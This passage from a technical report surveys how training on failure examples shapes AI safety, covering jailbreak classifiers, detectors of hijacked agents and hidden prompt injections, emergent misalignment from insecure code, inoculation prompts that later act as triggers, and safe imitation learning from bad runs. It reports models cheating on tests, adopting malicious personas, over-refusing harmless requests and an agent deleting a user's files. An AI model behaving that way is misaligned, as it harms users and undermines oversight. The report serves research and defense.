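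Explanations look more useful in safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on responses to harmful requests that stated a refusal, gave a reason for refusing, or did both. With 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 training examples, models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests than the others. These results don't necessarily conflict. An explanation of one arithmetic mistake may mislead a model about the next problem. In safety training, a model can easily learn to overuse a stock refusal because it fits any request, whereas a reason refers to what was wrong with the request.

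### From a hundred safety examples to two thousand

In an early and still influential experiment on the number of safety examples, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones, each paired with a safe response. In this report's terms, these safety examples are corrections without the failures. A model trained without these examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

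Only 100 safety examples made harmful responses less common, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them greatly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) still cites this experiment as evidence that having refusals make up about 5% of the training data is often enough.

The safety examples also increased false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues tested the models on 50 harmless prompts, such as questions about killing weeds, that resemble harmful ones. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training data, the model responded to more than half of these prompts as if they were dangerous. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On one reading test, its score went from 77.2% to 77.1%.

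Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such misleading harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested adding pairs with harmless requests close to the boundary. On new pairs, the false-alarm rate fell from 33% to 4%. Correct refusals also fell, from 92% to 88%, so missed failures rose by about half. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm a missed failure does.

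The form of the examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I...?") were more likely to comply with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models trained on instructions. An even mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. Even without safety training, the model would disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, then write an argument for the same claim when told to. Its ability to judge such claims seems not to have carried over to instructions. A developer whose log contains only one form of request should therefore rewrite some of the failures in other forms.

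A model can sometimes supply its own corrections. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranks harmful requests by how often the model responds unsafely over repeated attempts, and compares training on the hardest half with training on a random half. The method has to leave out requests that the model fails every time, because the model has produced no safe response to copy. Developers probably most want to fix those failures, and the corrections for them have to come from another source.

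### Turning one failure into a thousand

If failures are scarce, a language model can write more of them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The defense starts with one successful attack from each of six strategies. A language model summarizes how each attack works and writes up to 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful goals. The developer then trains a classifier on the attacks, the imitations and ordinary user queries, and blocks any prompt the classifier flags.

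This reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same six strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions of those strategies. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% without imitations and 1.3% with the full number. In the version without imitations, Peng and colleagues repeated the original attack until the dataset was the same size, a control that the experiment with two adapters lacked. The improvement therefore came from variety and not from extra training.

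Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that match the attacks. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 15. They were much less effective against altered attacks, a weakness they share with a filter that blocks `rm` but not `unlink`.

After training, the classifier blocked hardly any more ordinary queries than before. However, Peng and colleagues had set its cutoff to keep that increase small, and they trained and tested it on queries from the same collection, so false alarms could be more common among other users. They also didn't test a seventh strategy unrelated to the first six.

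This method could turn one logged deletion by the file agent into hundreds of examples with other commands and files. The language model that writes them must change only details that don't affect whether the deletion is forbidden. If it replaces the thesis with a temporary file that the agent made, the result is a permitted deletion labeled "forbidden", and training on it would cause false alarms. So the method needs few observed failures because the language model can already identify roughly why they were wrong.

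Peng and colleagues' defense also depends on someone noticing the first attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a working system that searches real traffic for new failures, has people confirm a small number, and retrains on them continuously. The paper criticizes systems that, like the memorizing learner, only store past attacks and look them up, because they generalize weakly to variants.

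### Failures of an unfamiliar kind

Most of these tests used new cases of familiar kinds. Two papers from October 2026 show how much harder unfamiliar kinds can be. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* evaluates detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an agent. The detectors were trained on roughly 9,000 recorded runs, and their accuracy fell only slightly on 35 new tasks. With tools that were missing from the training data, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so the one that looked best beforehand could be the wrong choice. The alarm thresholds set during training also stopped working.

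Much of the reversal came from parts of the input that the detectors had never learned to use. Randomly hiding tool information during training removed the reversal for one detector and nearly removed it for another. The thresholds could fail even without such inputs, so a developer would need to recheck them whenever an agent gets a new tool.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors of malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Only one detector handled every group of attacks, and its training data included inputs from the benchmark used to test it. The others missed most of the attacks unrelated to the user's task, even though some of these detectors caught more than 70% of attacks in simulated agent environments.

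The number of failures in these experiments ranges from one to thousands, largely because the learners had such different things to go with them.

| Study | Number of failures | What else the learner had | Test of generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (repairing refusals) | 1 harmful request with a refusal | Earlier safety training; 256 candidates to choose from | Other harmful requests: compliance returned to about its original level or below |
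| Peng and colleagues | 1 attack for each of 6 strategies | Up to 1,000 imitations per strategy; ordinary queries | New attacks: 99.6% fewer successes; altered strategies: 93.6% fewer |
| Alazraki and colleagues | 8 wrong answers in the prompt | A right answer to each problem | New mathematics problems: 1.6 points better than right answers alone |
| Hamdan and Yuret | 64 to 256 wrong answers for most of the gain | A pretrained model; right answers in one version | New questions from the same benchmark: 81% on ARC, against 66% with right answers alone |
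| Bianchi and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses | 20,000 ordinary instructions | New harmful requests: much safer with 500 to 1,000; harmless lookalikes: over half treated as dangerous with 2,000 |
| *Refuse without Refusal* | 256 to 2,048 safety examples | Reasons for refusing, in two of three versions | Harmless requests: fewest false alarms with reasons alone |
| *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* | Part of about 9,000 recorded runs | Safe runs | New tasks: little loss; new tools: rankings reversed and thresholds failed |

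## When showing failures teaches the model to produce them

Training a model to predict text that contains a failure makes the failure more probable, even if the surrounding text condemns it, whereas penalizing the failure makes it less probable. Hamdan and Yuret's wrong-answer adapter learned to produce wrong answers because it was trained to predict them, but it did no harm because they used it only to score options. Adding failures to the training data of the model that will perform the task is riskier, even if they are labeled as wrong.

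### Why a warning doesn't act as a penalty

Suppose the developer of the file agent writes training transcripts in which users ask for more disk space. In 90% of them, the agent lists the largest files and asks which ones to delete. The other 10% show deletions from the log, each introduced by the comment "Never do this". The loss on one of these transcripts has two parts:

−log p(warning, deletion | request) = −log p(warning | request) − log p(deletion | warning, request)

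Training reduces both. A model that fits the data perfectly will answer 10% of such requests with the warning and nearly always follow it with a forbidden deletion. If the developer had left the warnings out, the rate of forbidden deletions would also have been 10%.

The warnings let the model tell the two kinds of transcript apart. If the developer could make every answer begin with a list of files, the deletions would almost disappear. A model might also learn what the warnings mean indirectly, since its pretraining text includes many warnings that people obeyed, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

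### Vulnerable code under warnings

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on code with security flaws. One version of the data presented the code as correct, and another surrounded it with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Two more versions contained no vulnerable code, only prose about vulnerabilities or passing references to them in fiction and news. Each version also included clean code. Enkhbayar then gave the models new requests for database queries, file operations and login systems.

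| Training data | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs with "DO NOT USE" formatting |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code under warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities | 33.3% | 12% |
| References in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

The model trained on warnings wrote vulnerable code more than four times as often as the original model, and it included the warnings in every output. It learned the warning and the code as one pattern, which is what the loss rewards.

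Enkhbayar calls warnings equivalent to direct exposure because the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the two are equal. The paper gives no sample size, but all the rates for vulnerable code fit 30 outputs per condition, which would make the comparison 23 vulnerable outputs against 25. With samples that small, the warnings could have lowered the true rate by as much as 27 percentage points, or raised it somewhat. Chance could easily explain the increase from 16.7% to 33.3% with prose alone, but not the increase to 76.7%. The experiment covers only one kind of failure and one small model.

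To find out why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar applied a *sparse autoencoder* to a different model, Gemma-2-2B. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One feature associated with code execution measured 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without warnings, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. A classifier trained to recognize the internal activity behind vulnerable code without warnings also recognized the activity behind vulnerable code with warnings. Enkhbayar concludes that the model doesn't separate describing a vulnerability from creating one.

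This goes further than the evidence. The model was writing vulnerable code in both cases, so any feature that tracks such code should respond in both. The model could still represent the warning elsewhere without it affecting what the model writes.

Enkhbayar also tried to undo the training. Turning off four related features while the model was running left the rate at 88%, but fine-tuning the model again with those features turned off reduced it to 0%. Enkhbayar reports that prompts uniformly failed, but one that told the model its training might be compromised also reduced the rate to 0%. Another prompt, which said that security didn't matter, raised the rate from 7% to 20%. That 7% starting rate is hard to reconcile with the 76.7% in the main experiment, so the prompt results are weak evidence.

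### Passwords the model saw only in penalized text

A model that is penalized for a failure may have to memorize the failure to avoid it. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could later produce text it had memorized this way. The model was Pythia-160M, which is tiny by today's standards. It had to write 16-token passwords, with each token chosen from 26 options, so a model with no information would give each correct token a probability of 1/26.

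Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO taught it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 particular ones, again after "regular". It saw each of the 2,560 passwords 60 times, always as the rejected response, and Roger froze half of the network during this phase.
3. Roger trained the model to write 95% of the penalized passwords after the word "reverse", while continuing the penalties after "regular".

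The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, had appeared only as rejected responses. After "reverse", the model gave their tokens a probability about 13% higher than chance, averaged over eight runs. The model had learned a general way to retrieve what it had memorized, including responses it had memorized in order to avoid them.

The effect is real but very small. A 13% gain on each of 16 tokens makes a whole password about seven times as likely as it would be by chance, but that chance is about 1 in 4 × 10²², so nobody could extract a password this way. Roger also measured the gain at its highest point during the third phase. The gain appeared only in some model sizes, and only when Roger used the two prefixes, froze part of the network, and held out less than a quarter of the passwords. Most importantly, the third phase explicitly rewarded the model for retrieving penalized text, which ordinary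 safety training doesn't do.

The experiment shows that a penalty can store information, but it doesn't show that penalties normally backfire. Someone who can see a model's probabilities might also find penalized text by looking for outputs that are strangely improbable. The third deletion in the file agent's log involved a database password, so a developer should remove that password before training on the log, even if the log is used only for penalties.

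### From insecure code to bad advice

Imitating one narrow kind of failure can change a model's behavior in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. Their original experiment, recounted in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

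Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models showed no broad misalignment. The team attributed this to the answers no longer implying bad intentions.

Suppose the Bayesian learner from the earlier discussion of human learning believes that a helpful assistant would write insecure code for an ordinary request 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each such example then favors "malicious" by 50 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would write it, so the example favors neither. Fine-tuning can have a similar result without performing this calculation, if making the assistant more malicious in general is an easy way for the model to predict the training data.

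The purpose stated in the training prompts prevented less misalignment than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But when they added a note like the training prompts, saying that the question was for a class and had a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. Models trained on secure code had rates near zero with or without the note.

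Diluting the failures hid the problem in a similar way. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. Telling it to format its answers as Python strings raised this to 22.3%. The questions still had nothing to do with security, but the format resembled the coding data. A developer who lets a few failures into a large training set could therefore end up with a model that scores perfectly on ordinary tests but misbehaves in situations like those in the log.

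### Labels that the developer controls

Examples of failure can also help a model if the developer labels all the training text and controls the label when the model is in use. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models with 124 million parameters. To reduce toxic language, they scored every sentence in the pretraining data with an existing classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The models then trained on everything with the ordinary loss. To generate text, the researchers supplied the "good" marker and let the model continue.

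Labels reduced the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, and the models' general abilities stayed close to those of models without labels. Filtering out toxic documents also worked well, but for two other goals (avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code), filtering damaged general ability more than any other method tested. Unlikelihood training gave mixed results. Labels worked better when Korbak and colleagues used them from the beginning of pretraining than when they added them for the last half or the last tenth.

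In the disk-space example, a developer using the same method would put "bad" in front of the forbidden deletions and "good" in front of everything else. The model would still learn to delete files after "bad", but the developer would begin every answer with "good". Enkhbayar's model lacked this protection because it wrote the warnings itself.

Labeling doesn't protect a model completely. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would produce bad text, and over ten rounds all their models produced worse text. They also had an automatic classifier that could label every sentence. A developer with five known failures and a million unjudged records would first have to label those records, and any failure mislabeled "good" would teach the model to make that mistake when given the "good" label.

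### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Unlabeled failures can help too, if a later stage of training uses what the model learned from them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so any harm could not come from having less of it.

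They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Besides prompts and DPO, they used *steering*, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. These are toxicity scores on one of their two tests, from 0 to 100:

| Method | Clean pretraining data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
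| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on toxic data made the model more toxic when it was left untreated, but less toxic under every treatment. Weak steering of the model trained on toxic text worked better than strong steering of the clean model, and it did much less damage to general text prediction. Strong steering brought toxicity almost to zero but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

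Li and colleagues think that when a model is trained on few toxic examples, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering it away from toxicity disturbs those too. They think more examples make the representation more distinct. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of models trained on 4chan data. Past about 10%, adding more toxic data made steering less effective, although the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

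This suggests that removing every description of destructive deletions from pretraining data might make the deletions harder to prevent later. But the experiment covers only toxicity in small models, and toxic language is easier to recognize from the text alone than a forbidden deletion is.

### Asking for the failure during training

*Inoculation prompting* uses the idea behind the legitimate requests for insecure code. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, trains the model on the unwanted responses as usual, and leaves the request out when the model is in use. Two teams published the method under the same name in October 2025.

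In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of insecure code almost completely prevented emergent misalignment.

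These models still wrote insecure code. The instruction described malice, and it mainly kept the models from learning general malice. A developer who wants to prevent the insecure code itself needs an instruction that describes that code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested instructions of that kind. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on programming solutions that all cheated by producing only the answer that one visible test expected. When training included an instruction to write code that worked only on the given test, the model cheated less afterward than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than before training. Although the examples all cheated, the model could still learn the format and syntax of code from them.

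The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the failure more probable before training. Ordinary training raises a token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that token. If the file agent would delete the thesis in 2% of cases, training on that deletion pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.98. If an instruction to delete files recklessly raises the probability to 90%, the push is only 0.10, so training does less to change the model's behavior in general.

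Two findings support this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that instructions that didn't describe the unwanted behavior gave no protection, even when they closely resembled one that did. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the behavior before training usually protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure the correlation. In a fifth case, Qwen-2-7B, the instructions produced no cheating before training but still protected the model, so surprise may be only part of the explanation. The model may also learn during training to connect the failure with the instruction.

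How well inoculation works depends on the wording of the prompt. When Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave". Early results also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked to.

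### What separates harm from help

In the harmful cases, the failure was the model's answer to an ordinary request, the kind it also receives in use. Adding warnings, as Enkhbayar did, or mixing in helpful conversations did not change this. In the helpful cases, developers either paired the failures with a cue that they withheld or replaced in use, or suppressed the behavior in a later step. Korbak and colleagues replaced the "bad" marker with "good", the inoculation teams removed their instruction, and Li and colleagues suppressed the behavior with prompts, DPO or steering.

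A developer who wants to include labeled failures in training data can therefore start by checking whether the model could write the label itself after deployment. If so, the label gives no protection, whereas a label in the prompt can protect the model, but only as long as the prompts it receives after deployment don't resemble that label.

A prompt that resembles an instruction used in training can trigger the unwanted behavior, even if the prompt forbids it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Asked for its name in the format used for those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But putting that instruction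 back in the prompt raised the rate to almost 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the persona. The results varied greatly between runs, and with another inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to the original triggered the persona.

Training the model on responses it wrote itself under the instruction reduced the problem. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When it trained on its own responses, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment on other topics. The original instruction still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's responses. The result matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model normally trains on its own responses.

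*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found similar triggers when inoculation took place earlier in training and used an invented word. Even negated versions of the instruction often brought the bad behavior back. Searching for prompts with similar wording won't find every trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revived a behavior most strongly when they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the revival better than similarity of wording or meaning. That study covers two behaviors in one family of models and doesn't prove that the internal state causes the revival.

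If a developer inoculates the file agent with "Delete files without checking for backups", a user who later writes "Never delete files without checking for backups" might trigger the behavior they want to prevent. Tests of an inoculated agent should include prohibitions like this one as well as ordinary requests.

### Naming the forbidden word in a prompt

A prohibition in a prompt can also backfire without any special training. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. The instruction made the word more probable in 27% of the cases where the model used it anyway, and in 13% of the cases where the model obeyed. Most failures happened because the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it.

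Naming forbidden words usually helps a model avoid them. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised the share of Gemma-3-4B's descriptions that followed the rules from 34.0% to 91.2%.

Such an instruction works less well when the model was already likely to do what it forbids. In Rana's experiment, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when the word had originally been unlikely, and in 44% when the word's original probability was at least 80%. For the file agent, an instruction not to use `rm` would be least reliable when the agent would otherwise be most likely to use it.

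## Learning safe action from non-preferred demonstrations

A user's complaint about a file agent usually covers the whole session, which may contain forty commands. Suppose the agent listed some folders, opened a few files, moved others, and then deleted the only copy of a thesis. The complaint marks the session as bad but doesn't identify which step was wrong. A learner that treats all forty commands as failures will learn to avoid harmless ones, such as listing folders. The harmful command may also not be the mistaken one. When GPT-5.6 deleted a user's home directory, the mistake was an earlier step that changed the variable holding the directory's location.

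Researchers who train robots and other controllers study this problem as a form of *imitation learning*, or learning to act from recorded runs. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, where the state is everything the learner can observe about its situation. The simplest method, *behavioral cloning*, trains the policy to predict the recorded actions, with the same loss that developers use to fine-tune language models on demonstrations. The policy's errors can build up over a run, because one slightly wrong action can lead to a state that the recordings don't cover, where the next action is likely to be worse.

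A *non-preferred demonstration* is a recorded run labeled as one the learner should not imitate. In the usual setup, the learner has a few of these bad runs and many unlabeled runs, some good and some bad. It can't try out actions during training.

### Visits, costs and limits

Several of these methods compare policies by their *state-action visitation distribution*, which is the share of its time that a policy spends taking each action in each state. Formally,

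d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × (sum over t of γ^t × the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t)

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a step counts 37% as much as one 100 steps earlier. This distribution describes whole runs, because a policy can spend time in a state only if its earlier actions lead there.

A *constrained Markov decision process* is the standard model of pursuing a goal under a safety limit. Each step earns a reward and may incur a cost. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is no more than a limit b. A walking robot might earn reward for distance and incur a cost whenever a joint moves too fast. A limit above zero allows some violations, while a limit of zero matches a strict prohibition like the file agent's. In safe imitation learning, the learner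 can't see the rewards or the costs.

### Subtracting the bad runs

In 2023, Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, treated the unlabeled runs as a mixture. If a share α of the mixture comes from a bad policy and the rest from a good one, the visitation distributions satisfy

d_unlabeled = (1 − α) × d_good + α × d_bad

The labeled bad runs provide an estimate of d_bad, so the learner can solve for the good policy:

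d_good = (d_unlabeled − α × d_bad) / (1 − α)

This is the same kind of subtraction that PU learning uses to estimate false alarms without permitted examples.

Suppose the file agent faces a single situation, a nearly full disk, and either deletes something or asks the user. In bad runs it deletes 80% of the time. In good runs it deletes 10% of the time, always its own temporary files, though the log doesn't record who created a file. If 40% of the mixture is bad, the agent deletes in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38% of the unlabeled data. The learner's estimate of good behavior depends on the α it assumes:

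| Assumed α | Estimated deletions | Estimated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no subtraction) | 38% | 62% |
| 20% | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| 40% (correct) | 10% | 90% |
| 47.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | −4% | 104% |

If α is too low, some of the bad behavior stays in. If it is too high, the learner removes permitted deletions too, and eventually the estimate becomes impossible.

SafeDICE sets α to the largest value that leaves no probability negative, which is the minimum of d_unlabeled/d_bad over all states and actions. In the example this is 38/80, or 47.5%, so the learned agent always asks. This estimate would be right if the bad policy did something that the good policy never does. Otherwise it is too high, but if the good policy takes some action in some state only ε times as often as the bad policy does, the estimate misplaces at most a share ε of the good policy's behavior. (The paper gives a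 slightly smaller limit, ε/(1 + ε), because of a sign error in its proof.) Here ε is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the actual error is 10 percentage points.

In practice, a classifier trained to tell bad runs from unlabeled ones estimates the ratio at each recorded step. Because the method uses the smallest of these estimates, a single estimate that is far too low makes α too small everywhere, and the method removes too little bad behavior.

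The ratios also assign blame to steps. Each step gets the score

log [(d_unlabeled − α × d_bad) / ((1 − α) × d_unlabeled)]

A step that is equally common in bad and unlabeled runs, such as listing a folder, scores zero. With α at its correct value of 40%, asking scores +0.37 and deleting scores −1.33. SafeDICE then searches for the highest-scoring visitation distribution that a real policy could produce while staying close to the unlabeled data. This also lowers the weight of steps that usually lead to bad ones. Finally, the method clones the unlabeled runs using these weights. It would still penalize any harmless habit that happened to be more common in the bad runs.

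Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks with limits on position or joint speed. The last column of this table shows COptiDICE, which was given the true reward and cost of every step. Percentages are the share of runs that broke the limit.

| Task | Labeled bad runs | Unlabeled runs | Plain cloning: average cost | SafeDICE: average cost | COptiDICE: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
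| Cartpole | 80 | 5,000 | 184 (48%) | 155 (34%) | 98 (6%) |
| Walker | 10 | 2,000 | 152 (22%) | 69 (0%) | 78 (1%) |
| Quadruped | 50 | 2,000 | 178 (38%) | 148 (24%) | 130 (16%) |

SafeDICE earned about as much reward as plain cloning on all three tasks. The good runs had average costs of 72, 56 and 97, so SafeDICE removed most of the excess cost on Walker but only about a quarter of it on Cartpole and a little over a third on Quadruped. On Cartpole, some random starting positions made violations unavoidable.

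SafeDICE's advantage over the other methods grew as Jang and colleagues reduced the number of labeled bad runs on Walker from 50 to 5. They also tested fixed values of α from 0 to 0.8 on the same task. Results varied considerably, and choosing α automatically worked best.

One of the other methods combined cloning with a gradient ascent penalty on the actions in bad runs, much like the penalties used on language models. On Walker it broke the limit in 27% of runs, more often than cloning without a penalty. Jang and colleagues had chosen not to base their method on maximizing distance from the bad policy because that distance has no upper bound, so training can keep increasing it without converging. *UNIQ* (2024) later aimed to maximize distance from an undesired policy, using unlabeled data to estimate its objective.

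### Inferring the cost of each step

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, estimate a cost between 0 and 1 for every step, using only labels on whole runs. They train a model to give groups of bad runs, called bags, a higher average cost than bags of unlabeled runs. They compare bags because a single unlabeled run may be just as bad as a run labeled bad. If 30% of unlabeled runs are good, a bag of eight has a 94% chance of containing at least one good run, which usually lowers the bag's average cost.

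The loss is −log σ(average cost of the bad bag − average cost of the unlabeled bag), where σ is the logistic function, as in direct preference optimization. Each update raises the estimated cost of every step in the bad bag and lowers that of every step in the unlabeled bag by the same total amount. These changes tend to cancel out for a step that is equally common in both bags, such as listing a folder, while steps that are more common in bad runs end up with higher costs.

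To save computation, SafeMIL uses fragments of 5 or 10 steps instead of whole runs. Many fragments of a bad run contain nothing wrong, so their labels are false, but the averages over the 128 fragments in each bag still differ. After training, the method clones the unlabeled runs, weighting each by exp(−2 × estimated cost), so a run with an estimated cost of 1 gets 14% of the weight of a run with an estimated cost of 0.

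Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL with 50 bad and 200 unlabeled runs on three tasks with speed limits and three that involve moving around hazards. They measured cost relative to COptiDICE, so 0 matches that method and a negative cost is safer. Reward is in parentheses, where 1 matches COptiDICE's reward. The preference method in the table is a version of T-REX that treats every unlabeled run as better than every bad one.

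| Task | Plain cloning | Preference method | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 (0.97) | 9.3 (0.96) | 6.9 (0.97) | 1.2 (0.99) |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 (0.87) | 60.4 (0.80) | 142.6 (0.88) | 10.2 (0.87) |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 (1.00) | 25.7 (0.99) | 41.0 (1.01) | 0.9 (0.95) |
| Circling between boundaries | 83.4 (1.08) | 4.8 (0.88) | 65.4 (1.04) | 39.2 (0.94) |
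| Reaching goals | 10.3 (1.70) | 11.0 (1.59) | 11.1 (1.75) | 5.6 (1.46) |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 (1.02) | −15.1 (0.90) | −11.1 (1.08) | −10.3 (0.95) |

SafeMIL was much safer on the speed tasks and lost little reward. It also did best at reaching goals. However, the preference method was far safer on the circling task, and SafeMIL did no better than plain cloning at pressing buttons. Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative. That ratio compares distances from COptiDICE's cost, so it would change with a different reference method.

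They varied the size of the bags but not the number of bad runs. Larger bags made the swimmer safer. On the goal task, bag sizes of one and eight led to slightly safer behavior than larger sizes, so comparing groups may not always be necessary.

SafeDICE did worse here than in the tests in its original paper. On four of the six tasks, it was at most slightly safer than plain behavior cloning.

### Penalizing actions for what follows

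Burnwal and colleagues built SafeMIL's unlabeled set from only low-cost and high-cost runs, leaving out everything in between, which made the data unusually tidy. Their next method, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), allows unlabeled runs of any cost, provided most earn high rewards.

OSIL also learns a cost for each step by comparing bad runs with unlabeled ones. A second loss trains the model to give similar representations to steps from the same short stretch of a run. OSIL then estimates the total future cost of taking an action and then following the policy. This could let it penalize the step that changed the home directory's location, even though the damage came later.

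The method starts from a constrained problem, which is to imitate the unlabeled runs as closely as possible while keeping the expected estimated cost below a limit. In practice, it minimizes

cloning loss + λ × estimated future cost

The weight λ rises when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones and falls when they look safer. The original limit doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer can make the agent more or less cautious but can't specify how much real cost to allow.

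Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the same six tasks, with 50 bad runs for each. On average, OSIL had a little over a third of the excess cost of the best alternative. It was about as safe as a method trained on the true rewards and costs, and its reward remained competitive. Several of the other methods also did well on Walker. Burnwal and colleagues did not test SafeMIL, so their results don't show whether OSIL or SafeMIL is better.

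Burnwal and colleagues trained OSIL on the circling task with 5, 10, 20 and 50 bad runs. Safety declined gradually as the number fell, though OSIL stayed ahead of the other methods throughout. They attribute the decline to fewer runs covering a smaller range of bad behavior. Using fewer unlabeled runs also reduced safety. When they replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the bad runs with ordinary ones, OSIL got steadily worse, but at 20% it still beat the alternatives.

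They also compared the estimated costs with the simulator's. The model recovered the true total cost of a run well on three tasks and partly on the other three. Giving OSIL the true costs made almost no difference on the speed tasks and improved safety on the circling task. On the goal and button tasks, OSIL was safe with the estimated costs but earned less reward than with the true ones. The likely reason is that the learned costs also penalize harmless actions that are common in bad runs.

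On two tasks, Burnwal and colleagues mixed the unsafe runs with runs that had only done the job badly, and none of the methods learned to act safely. A robot can fail to reach a goal by standing still, going in circles or heading in almost any direction, and 50 runs can't cover all of these and the unsafe behavior too. Complaints about a file agent would contain the same mixture, since some would be about lost files and others about unfinished work. A developer should separate the two kinds of complaint before training, for the same reason that it helps to record why each deletion was wrong.

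### Adding demonstrations of good behavior

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, give the learner an expert run as well as bad runs and unlabeled ones. Their method, ContraDICE, minimizes

KL(d, d_expert) − α × KL(d, d_bad)

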